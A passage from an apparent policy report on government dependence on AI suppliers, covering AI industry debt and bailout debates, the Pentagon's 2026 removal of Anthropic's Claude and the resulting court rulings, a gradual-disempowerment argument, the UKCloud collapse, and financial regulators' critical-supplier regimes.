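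An AI company's failure would also affect customers differently from a bank's, because they would lose a tool rather than access to their own money. Many could open an account with a competitor the same day, but organisations that have built their systems around one model would need longer, as the Pentagon's attempt to withdraw Anthropic's model Claude helps to show. The financial reason for a rescue is therefore the closest to 2008 and the easiest to check against figures.

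### How much the industry has borrowed

For years the big technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own revenues, but those revenues no longer cover the spending. Myers West's June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year.

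The Federal Reserve examined the resulting debt in a report on financial stability published on 13 November 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt connected with advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

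The table gives the main estimates. They overlap, so they should not be added together.

| What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $800 billion |
| AI commitments that do not count as debt on big technology companies' balance sheets | About $3 trillion |
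| Exposure of the largest American banks | Close to $1 trillion |

The figures for the seven companies' debt and for the banks come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The $3 trillion figure comes from Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026), which adds that the companies' leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than their debt.

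Many of these commitments involve a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to carry out one project. The vehicle borrows the money and builds the data centre, and a technology company agrees to rent it for many years. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, not the technology company's. But the vehicle can repay its lenders only while the technology company keeps paying rent.

Much of the expected income also comes from a few AI developers. Myers West lists OpenAI's promises to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its own customers. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, several suppliers, some of which depend on each other, would lose a large customer at the same time.

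Chipmakers have taken on a further risk that resembles AIG's, which sold protection against losses that turned out to arrive all together. The Federal Reserve found that chipmakers often guarantee the future value of their chips, which reassures lenders who accept the chips as collateral. If a chipmaker promises that a customer's chips will still be worth $5 billion in three years, and they sell for $2 billion in a slump, the chipmaker owes $3 billion. It would probably owe similar sums on many other guarantees just as its own sales were falling.

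Banks look much safer than in 2008. The Federal Reserve judged them sound, with capital close to record levels. Losing a tenth of that $1 trillion exposure, about $100 billion, would hurt the largest banks. But the exposure includes loans to utilities and highly profitable technology companies, most of which could keep repaying their loans even if several AI developers failed. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and disclose less, may pose more of the danger. Myers West notes that in May the Financial Stability Board warned about the funds' lack of transparency and willingness to lend to weaker borrowers.

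### The market falls of autumn 2026

Investors' confidence in the industry dropped sharply that autumn. On 30 October the Nasdaq fell by more than 3.5% and shares in the chipmaker Intel by as much as 30%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). A larger sell-off followed on 5 November, two days after elections in which, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026), voters overwhelmingly rejected data centres. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Nvidia fell 9% and CoreWeave 12%. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month, and the Nasdaq Composite was on track to finish at least 10%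 below its 6 October record.

A fall in share prices does not drain a company's cash the way a run drains a bank's, because shareholders who want to leave must find a buyer and cannot ask the company for their money back. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be investors refusing to supply new money, which could be fatal to a company that spends far more than it earns. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Warren's letter. But a collapse of this kind would probably take months, whereas RBS ran short of money in under a week.

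The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. This suggests that lenders were not counting on a government rescue, since they would otherwise have had less reason to pay so much for protection. But CoreWeave is much smaller than the leading developers' main backers, so its case is weak evidence of what lenders expect for OpenAI.

A crash could still damage the economy without bringing down a bank. By the Open Markets Institute's figures, American shares were worth more than twice the country's annual output in March 2026, compared with 1.5 times at the peak of the dot-com boom, and about 60% of Americans owned some. Shareholders who felt poorer after a crash would spend less. A few weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". But a government can respond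 to a recession with lower interest rates and help for households. It would gain little by rescuing one unprofitable developer, because share prices would already have fallen.

### Could a competitor take over?

Sacks's replacement argument works well for a company that fails because of its own mistakes. Its customers move to competitors, which may gain from the failure. Few large banks could have taken on a failed rival's customers in October 2008, when most were short of money themselves.

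The argument is weaker if the companies are likely to fail together. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail that year is 1 in 100,000. If the failures share a cause, such as investors losing faith in AI, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without much of the industry collapsing too, because so many companies have deals with it and so many investors treat it as a proxy for AI as a whole. Myers West's list of contracts supports this. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI, so a slump severe enough to ruin OpenAI would not necessarily ruin them.

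Much of what an AI company owns or rents would also survive its bankruptcy. Leicht points out that many of the planned data centres do not exist yet, so a slump would cancel future spending more than it would destroy existing assets. Other companies could hire the engineers and use the existing buildings and chips, which are easier to reuse than a car factory. This makes a rescue less necessary, although the new owners would pay far less than the original price and the lenders would bear much of the difference. Customers could still lose their service during the bankruptcy even if the hardware survives, which is a separate legal problem.

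Money from shareholders also protects lenders. Losing a twentieth of its assets can make a bank insolvent, but a technology company that has raised half its money from shareholders can lose nearly half its assets before its lenders lose anything. The largest companies also have strong cash flows, which the Federal Reserve says have limited their need to borrow. Lenders have less protection at smaller firms such as CoreWeave, and less at the large companies than the balance sheets suggest, because some of their leases and guarantees are not recorded there.

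Leicht thinks politics also makes a rescue less likely. The American government saved carmakers in 2008–09 partly because they employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections. OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California, and AI is unpopular. Leicht adds that a company asking for a bailout would have to explain why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. This is a good debating point but a weak economic argument, because competition can push prices below what a company needs to repay its debts, however useful its product is.

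People who warn about a rescue disagree about how likely it is. Myers West told senators that a bailout was "arguably already underway". The Open Markets Institute expects companies to plead for one, but thinks they would have a weak case because their collapse would not spread losses as a bank's does. Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Their strongest shared point is that companies can get government support through tax credits and guarantees long before they fail, and that each measure gives the government more to lose if they do.

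### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2008 governments received bank shares in return for new money. The 2026 proposals would give the public shares in AI companies while those companies are thriving, in most cases without payment.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill of 18 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. An independent seven-member commission would hold the shares in a fund and use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that harm the public. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business. At valuations from that month, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would pay every American just over $1,000.

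President Trump spoke favourably of a different arrangement, a "partnership" between the companies and the public. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that officials had discussed companies voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Sacks, who had left office by June, warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could give the state dangerous control over information. None of these plans had taken effect by late October, although Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some large state pension funds already stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

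Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to offer the government shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates the company harshly or lets it fail. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, similarly objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' valuations and encourage the government to remove regulations that hinder them.

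Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares and would owe nothing. But if share prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and the payment to each American would probably shrink too. Voters who relied on that money would have a new reason to support a rescue. Britain put much of its money into RBS when it already owned most of the bank. A public stake could therefore make a bailout more likely, unless the law that created it ruled out putting in more money.

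### Promises not to rescue

Democrats in Congress have tried to rule out a bailout in advance. On 28 October 2026, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a resolution in the House of Representatives that failing AI companies should go into bankruptcy. The resolution is not binding, and it also opposes rescuing financial institutions that become insolvent because of their AI investments (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*).

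Senator Adam Schiff made a similar promise in the Wall Street Journal in November. In Schiff (2026), *No AI company is too big to fail*, which reproduces the article, he writes that investors may be gambling that the government will save them as it did in 2008, and he promises that "we won't bail them out." Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that Schiff planned to introduce his own resolution and would be the first senator to do so.

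Lenders have reason to doubt a government's promise not to rescue a failing company, because keeping it may look like the wrong choice once a crisis has begun. In 2008 the US House reversed its vote against the bank rescue within four days. A nonbinding resolution would be even easier to abandon.

The promise to let an AI developer go bankrupt is still fairly believable, since competitors could serve many of its customers and others could buy its assets. The promise about banks is much harder to believe. If losses on data centres threatened a large bank, the government would face the same choice as in 2008, with deposits and payments at stake. It might then protect the AI industry's lenders without giving the industry itself any money. Schiff also wants regulators to act before a crisis to reduce risky lending by banks, including regional ones, and by pension funds. That would make his promise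 more believable, because a government is more likely to let a company fail when its lenders can afford the loss.

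## The Pentagon's attempt to withdraw Claude

A government may also have to manage without an AI system because it has chosen to stop using it, even when the company that makes it is thriving and needs no bailout. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove Anthropic's products, including the AI model Claude, within 180 days. This is the best-documented attempt by a state to remove an AI system it relied on, largely because of two lawsuits.

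### How a contract dispute became a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

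Anthropic's terms always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

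On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later counted it against the government that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second as essential.

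Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and saying they were "very close here". The 180-day removal order followed on 5 March.

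### Why two courts reached different answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government. The table compares the rulings, using Lin's order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

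| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive Pentagon systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech, led to the exclusion |

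The two readings of the law are compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but Congress had given the D.C. Circuit sole authority over cases under the broader one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought even the broader law required deception. She warned that otherwise any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

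The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that senior officials had welcomed the chance for a public fight. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is enough to account for the Pentagon dropping a supplier whose terms it disliked. It would account much less convincingly for the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing that ban.

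Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. They do not let the government cut Anthropic off from contractors' other business or from every federal agency. Lin never questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her final order preserves it.

The courts also disagreed about how much control a supplier keeps over a model it has delivered. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But the government offered no evidence to rebut Anthropic's statement that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

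Both points seem right, and they mean that depending on an AI supplier causes problems more slowly than depending on a bank does. A military that falls out with its AI supplier still has a working model, but the model gradually falls behind those its rivals use.

### What it took to replace Claude

Switching costs, meaning the time, money and capability lost in replacing one supplier or system with another, varied widely across the government. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week of the president's order, and the government's personnel office blocked access at once. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor who said that ten defence start-ups had already begun replacing Claude in their military work. These examples show how quickly an organisation can stop using a model, but not how well it copes afterwards.

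The military had more to replace. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, and staff used it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. It was also part of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting that the Pentagon buys from the data company Palantir. Many of Maven's automated workflows were built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

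Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some of that time would have been needed even without the ban, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version of Claude before using it. The lost productivity is more clearly a result of the ban. Some staff went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. Developers lost AI agents they had built to sift through data, and one contractor complained that operators had only just become comfortable with AI.

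Some users delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

The Pentagon had several other possible suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But the progress of the removal shows that a signed contract was not yet a working replacement.

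| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 12 | The Pentagon's AI chief expects to need over a month to start replacing Claude in Iran operations |
| 8 June | 95 | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are still in testing for classified systems |
| 1 September | 180 | Deadline |
| 10 September | 189 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 30 September | 209 | Michael's target for the rest |
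| 11 October | 220 | Palantir's technology chief says the replacement is complete |

The March entry comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and the June entry from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael gave his figures to reporters at a conference (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He added that Maven had moved months earlier.

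So the Pentagon missed its own deadline, probably by only about a month. It is unclear whether officials formally exempted the remaining systems or finished late. Lin's March court order does not obviously excuse the delay. It temporarily blocked the measures that Anthropic challenged in her court, but expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The order may still have encouraged staff who hoped that Claude would return.

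The main evidence that the Pentagon finished withdrawing Claude comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that the change had no operational impact and that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know about Maven, but he also had a commercial reason to make the change sound painless, because he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to switch between models.

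The legal dispute was still unresolved at the start of December. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force until a court rules otherwise. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the administration did not fully agree about the company. Lin's order also cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

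### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

Culpepper and Reinke's idea of the outside option is also useful for comparing what Anthropic stood to lose by accepting the government's terms with what it stood to lose by refusing them. They did not apply the idea to AI suppliers themselves.

The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage, since it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the contract accounted for no more than 5% of the revenue Anthropic expected that year, and possibly much less. But contractors also paid for Claude, so the contract understates how much of Anthropic's income depended on the military.

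By the same estimate, the main threat was to Anthropic's other business, since even $2 billion is 20 times the most the contract could bring in each year. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high figure, but customers were clearly nervous. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it. By September Anthropic was claiming that the designation had already cost it billions in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

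Foreign income also protects an American AI company less than it protected HSBC when the bank refused capital from the British government, because the American government can restrict what the company sells to foreigners. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic in June to limit foreign access to two of its newest models.

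On these figures Anthropic looks more like Wells Fargo, which protested and then signed, but Anthropic refused. One explanation is that accepting would have harmed Anthropic more than it would most companies. Anthropic said in court papers that removing the limits would undermine the purpose its founders created it for, and it might have lost staff and customers who believed in that purpose.

Anthropic may also have refused because it expected the courts to protect it. Suppose, using invented figures, that accepting the terms would have cost it $1 billion, losing the contract $0.1 billion and the wider measures another $3 billion. If the wider measures were certain to last, refusing would have cost $3.1 billion, and Anthropic should have accepted. If they had only a one in four chance of surviving in court, the expected cost of refusing was $0.85 billion, and it should have refused. Independent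 courts can therefore act as an outside option for a company with no safe market elsewhere. Anthropic won back most of its freedom to deal with contractors, but only after months of uncertainty, and it lost on the Pentagon's own systems.

The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI proved him right within hours. Woll found that when governments needed banks to share the cost of a rescue, the banks gained from failing to organise. Failing to organise had the opposite effect on AI suppliers, because the Pentagon could replace one company with its competitors. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models.

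OpenAI's experience suggests that this could happen in practice. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after pressure from staff and the public. The government may therefore have ended up with restrictions fairly similar to some that it had punished Anthropic for keeping.

### A bearable price or a growing dependence

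There is a strong case that the withdrawal was bearable. The Pentagon took about seven months, during a conflict with Iran, to replace a model it used in classified systems, although one contractor had expected certification alone to take a year or more. Michael, who was defending a policy he had helped to create, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts could be true, since the models changed a good deal in the six months between them.

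Nobody has published the financial cost of the change or measured how well the military performed during it. An official told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That difference mostly reflects the limits of the Pentagon's own platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so it is poor evidence that the replacement models were worse.

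There is also good evidence that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on Claude. The government called Anthropic a threat to national security, yet insisted that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months. According to Reuters, the military kept using Claude in the Iran conflict after the ban. The phase-out would have been harder if Anthropic had been unwilling to help, or if the installed models had needed its permission to run. Michael himself said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

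The delay alone is weaker evidence, because large organisations take months to replace even ordinary software, and some staff waited because they expected a settlement, not because they could not work without Claude. An AI system is critical if a state cannot interrupt its function without serious harm and cannot quickly replace the system. Maven's work may well have met the first condition, but Claude probably did not meet the second, because several competitors could do the job once the Pentagon had tested them. The military depended heavily on having a capable model in its classified systems, but much less on Claude in particular.

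### Does leaving get harder as reliance deepens?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their institutions through many small, sensible decisions to use AI, without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and armies now look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at people's work, organisations that use it outperform those that do not, so even reluctant ones adopt it. People then contribute less to these organisations and have less influence over them. Changes in one area also reinforce changes in another, for example when companies that gain from AI use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could eventually be impossible to reverse.

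Military planning shows how the early stages might work. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four, assuming a 40-hour week. Palantir sells the software, so the figures may be flattering. But an army that had reorganised around a saving close to that would struggle to go back. It would need to find and train planners again, and until then would be slower than an enemy that had kept its AI.

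The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with other companies' AI and did not try to return the work to people. The staff who went back to Excel came closest to working without AI. The case is therefore direct evidence about leaving a supplier, while the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about whether people can take back work they have handed to machines. Even if Sankar is right that the change had no operational impact, that does not answer the paper's argument.

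One withdrawal also cannot show whether leaving gets harder over time. The Treasury dropped Claude in a week, while the military, which had built it into more of its work, needed about seven months. This suggests that deeper reliance makes leaving slower, but it was not the only difference, since the Treasury did not have to certify a replacement for targeting systems. A better test would compare this removal with a later one from the same systems, after several more years of use, and record how much work staff could still do without any AI.

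Michael concluded that the Pentagon should use several models at once. This should make it easier to drop any one supplier, and it would have shortened the scramble of 2026. It may also make the military more willing to build AI into everything it does, because the risk of losing a particular model would seem less serious. In that case the Pentagon could come to depend more on AI overall, even as it relies less on each company.

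## Whether a critical AI supplier could be restructured like a bank

The Pentagon took about seven months to leave a supplier that was solvent and willing to help. A supplier that runs out of money may not last that long. Its customers would then need something like bank resolution, in which a government reorganises the supplier while its service continues. The government would have to know who relied on the supplier, have the legal power to step in, keep the computers and staff working, and find someone to pay.

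### What happened to UKCloud

A useful precedent is UKCloud, a British company that hosted computer systems for government departments, NHS trusts, police forces and councils. It lost £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million in the year to March 2020, and its accounts later showed that it needed another £30 million to keep trading. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that at the start of October 2022 the Cabinet Office began telling customers to move elsewhere. On 25 October a court put the company into liquidation and appointed an official receiver to wind it up.

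In *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, Quin (2022), the minister responsible, told Parliament that public services came first but that taxpayers should not have to bail out a private company. The government covered the receiver's costs and expected to fund the service for about six weeks. According to *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (Trendall, 2022), customers first heard that business would continue as usual. About a week into November, the liquidators raised prices sevenfold and backdated the increase to the start of the month. A customer that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000. An NHS software supplier had earlier estimated that it would need three months to move, about twice as long as the funding was expected to last.

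UKCloud's services have since closed and its customers have moved to other suppliers, according to the official notice *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. The Cabinet Office first estimated that the liquidation might cost it £40 million. It provided £20 million and had recovered £2.5 million by May 2024, according to *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse* (Trendall, 2024).

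So the government helped customers leave without saving the company, at a fairly low cost. This was easier because most departments had reportedly moved before the collapse and much larger cloud companies could take the rest. The price rise is more worrying for anyone relying on ordinary insolvency law. The liquidators raised prices because the law barred them from running the company at a loss, whereas bank resolution is mainly meant to keep services going.

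A failing American AI company would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which usually lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. This is less disruptive than liquidation, but the company can ask the court to let it drop contracts that lose money. A foreign tax agency with a cheap contract could easily lose it this way.

### Finding out who depends on a supplier

Financial regulators have made the most progress on identifying critical technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of all their technology contracts. Its chapter on *Managing of ICT third-party risk* also requires them to mark the contracts that support critical functions. Supervisors used these registers to identify the suppliers that the whole sector relied on, as ESMA's *The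 European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They named 19, including cloud companies, data centres, network providers and financial technology specialists, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". When deciding whether a supplier is critical under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury considers how much essential activities depend on it and the number and type of financial firms that use it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, which came under the regime on 13 July 2026.

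Registers are especially useful for AI because much of the dependence is indirect. A bank might buy fraud-detection software from a small company that uses an AI developer's model, and the developer might rent its computers from Amazon. The bank has signed only one contract but relies on all three companies. DORA's criteria for naming critical suppliers therefore include indirect reliance through subcontractors.

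But both regimes cover only finance, so they would not help a government find out which of its tax offices, hospitals or military bases relied on a particular model. The British list also includes no specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft supply AI models as well as cloud services. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to add specific AI companies as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The law would allow this, since it does not limit how many suppliers the Treasury can designate, as the government notes in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

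### Powers that are hard to use on a critical supplier

Governments also have some strong legal powers. The table shows the most drastic one in each regime and the main obstacle to using it.

| Rules | Most drastic power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's critical third parties regime | Ban a supplier from serving financial firms | The ban must not threaten financial stability or confidence |
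| DORA | Make financial firms stop using a supplier's service | It is a last resort, and firms must have time to move |
| The EU's AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model | Everyone in the EU who relies on the model may lose it |

Under the British condition, in Part XVIII of the Act, regulators can ban a supplier only if the financial system can manage without it, so the most important suppliers are the safest from a ban. Regulators can also attach conditions to a supplier's services, which is a more realistic threat because the services can continue.

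DORA's fines are small relative to a supplier's annual turnover. The official text on EUR-Lex caps them at 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it would pay at most $1 million a day. Over six months that comes to about $180 million, or half a percent of its annual turnover. Under this provision, supervisors can fine a supplier only for withholding information, obstructing an investigation or failing to report on what it has done. They cannot fine it for openly rejecting a recommendation to make its service safer, though they can publicise the refusal and put pressure on its customers.

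Foreign suppliers are harder to control. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months for financial firms to keep using it. This gives regulators a local company to deal with, but the model, engineers and computers may all be elsewhere. Regulators can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the foreign government does not object.

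The AI Act covers developers wherever they have their headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or use *Article 93* to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these restrictions on a model's availability as the most extreme case. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice", which is sensible because a recall would cause the interruption that a critical user fears.

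These rules help regulators improve or stop a service. They do not let regulators take control of a failing AI company, replace its managers and move its contracts to a new owner over a weekend, as bank resolution does. A European government could keep an American model out of its market, but it would have much less power to keep the model available if the company went bankrupt. The American government might also restrict the supply, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

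### What has to keep running

In one respect an AI supplier is easier to replace than a bank. A bank cannot reopen on Monday without accurate records of what it owes each customer, and no competitor has those records. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which another company can copy and run. If nobody can obtain a failed developer's weights, many users could switch to an open-weight model. The best of these trail the leading models by some months. A tax agency could probably manage with a model as good as the one it used some months earlier. An army or a cybersecurity agency has more to lose from falling behind because its opponents are also improving.

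A copy of the weights is useless without computers to run it on, though. Suppose AI services use 100 units of computing capacity, 30 at the failed supplier and 70 at its competitors. If the competitors have spare capacity equal to a tenth of what they use, they can take on only 7 more units, enough for less than a quarter of the failed supplier's customers. The failed supplier's own computers still exist, but someone has to pay for the data centres and electricity and persuade the engineers to stay. A government would therefore need to keep the weights, computers and staff together for weeks or months.

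Customers' data raises a separate problem. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that a company's privacy policy and European data protection law can limit what a buyer may do with data from a bankrupt AI company. Customers probably never agreed, for example, to let their data train a competitor's model. DORA deals with a simpler part of the problem by requiring contracts to guarantee that financial firms can get their data back if a supplier becomes insolvent.

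AI services are also less prone to runs than banks. Customers who leave an AI service reduce its future income, but they also free up its computers, so the service may run faster for those who stay. Customers could still rush to leave if competitors have little spare capacity. If customers need 30 units and competitors have only 7 available, everyone has a reason to move first, and a public warning that a supplier is in trouble could start the rush.

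### Outages and shared faults

Most interruptions do not have financial causes. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. The table is based on Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Reported cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | Routing error | 34 minutes, with more errors later |
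| Claude | Infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time |
| Grok | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services |

Users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, according to Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*. Individual outages are common, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rarely fail at once, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The companies have not identified a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or a sign that the services shared a hidden dependency. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, apologised to "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure affected other organisations that used the company's computers.

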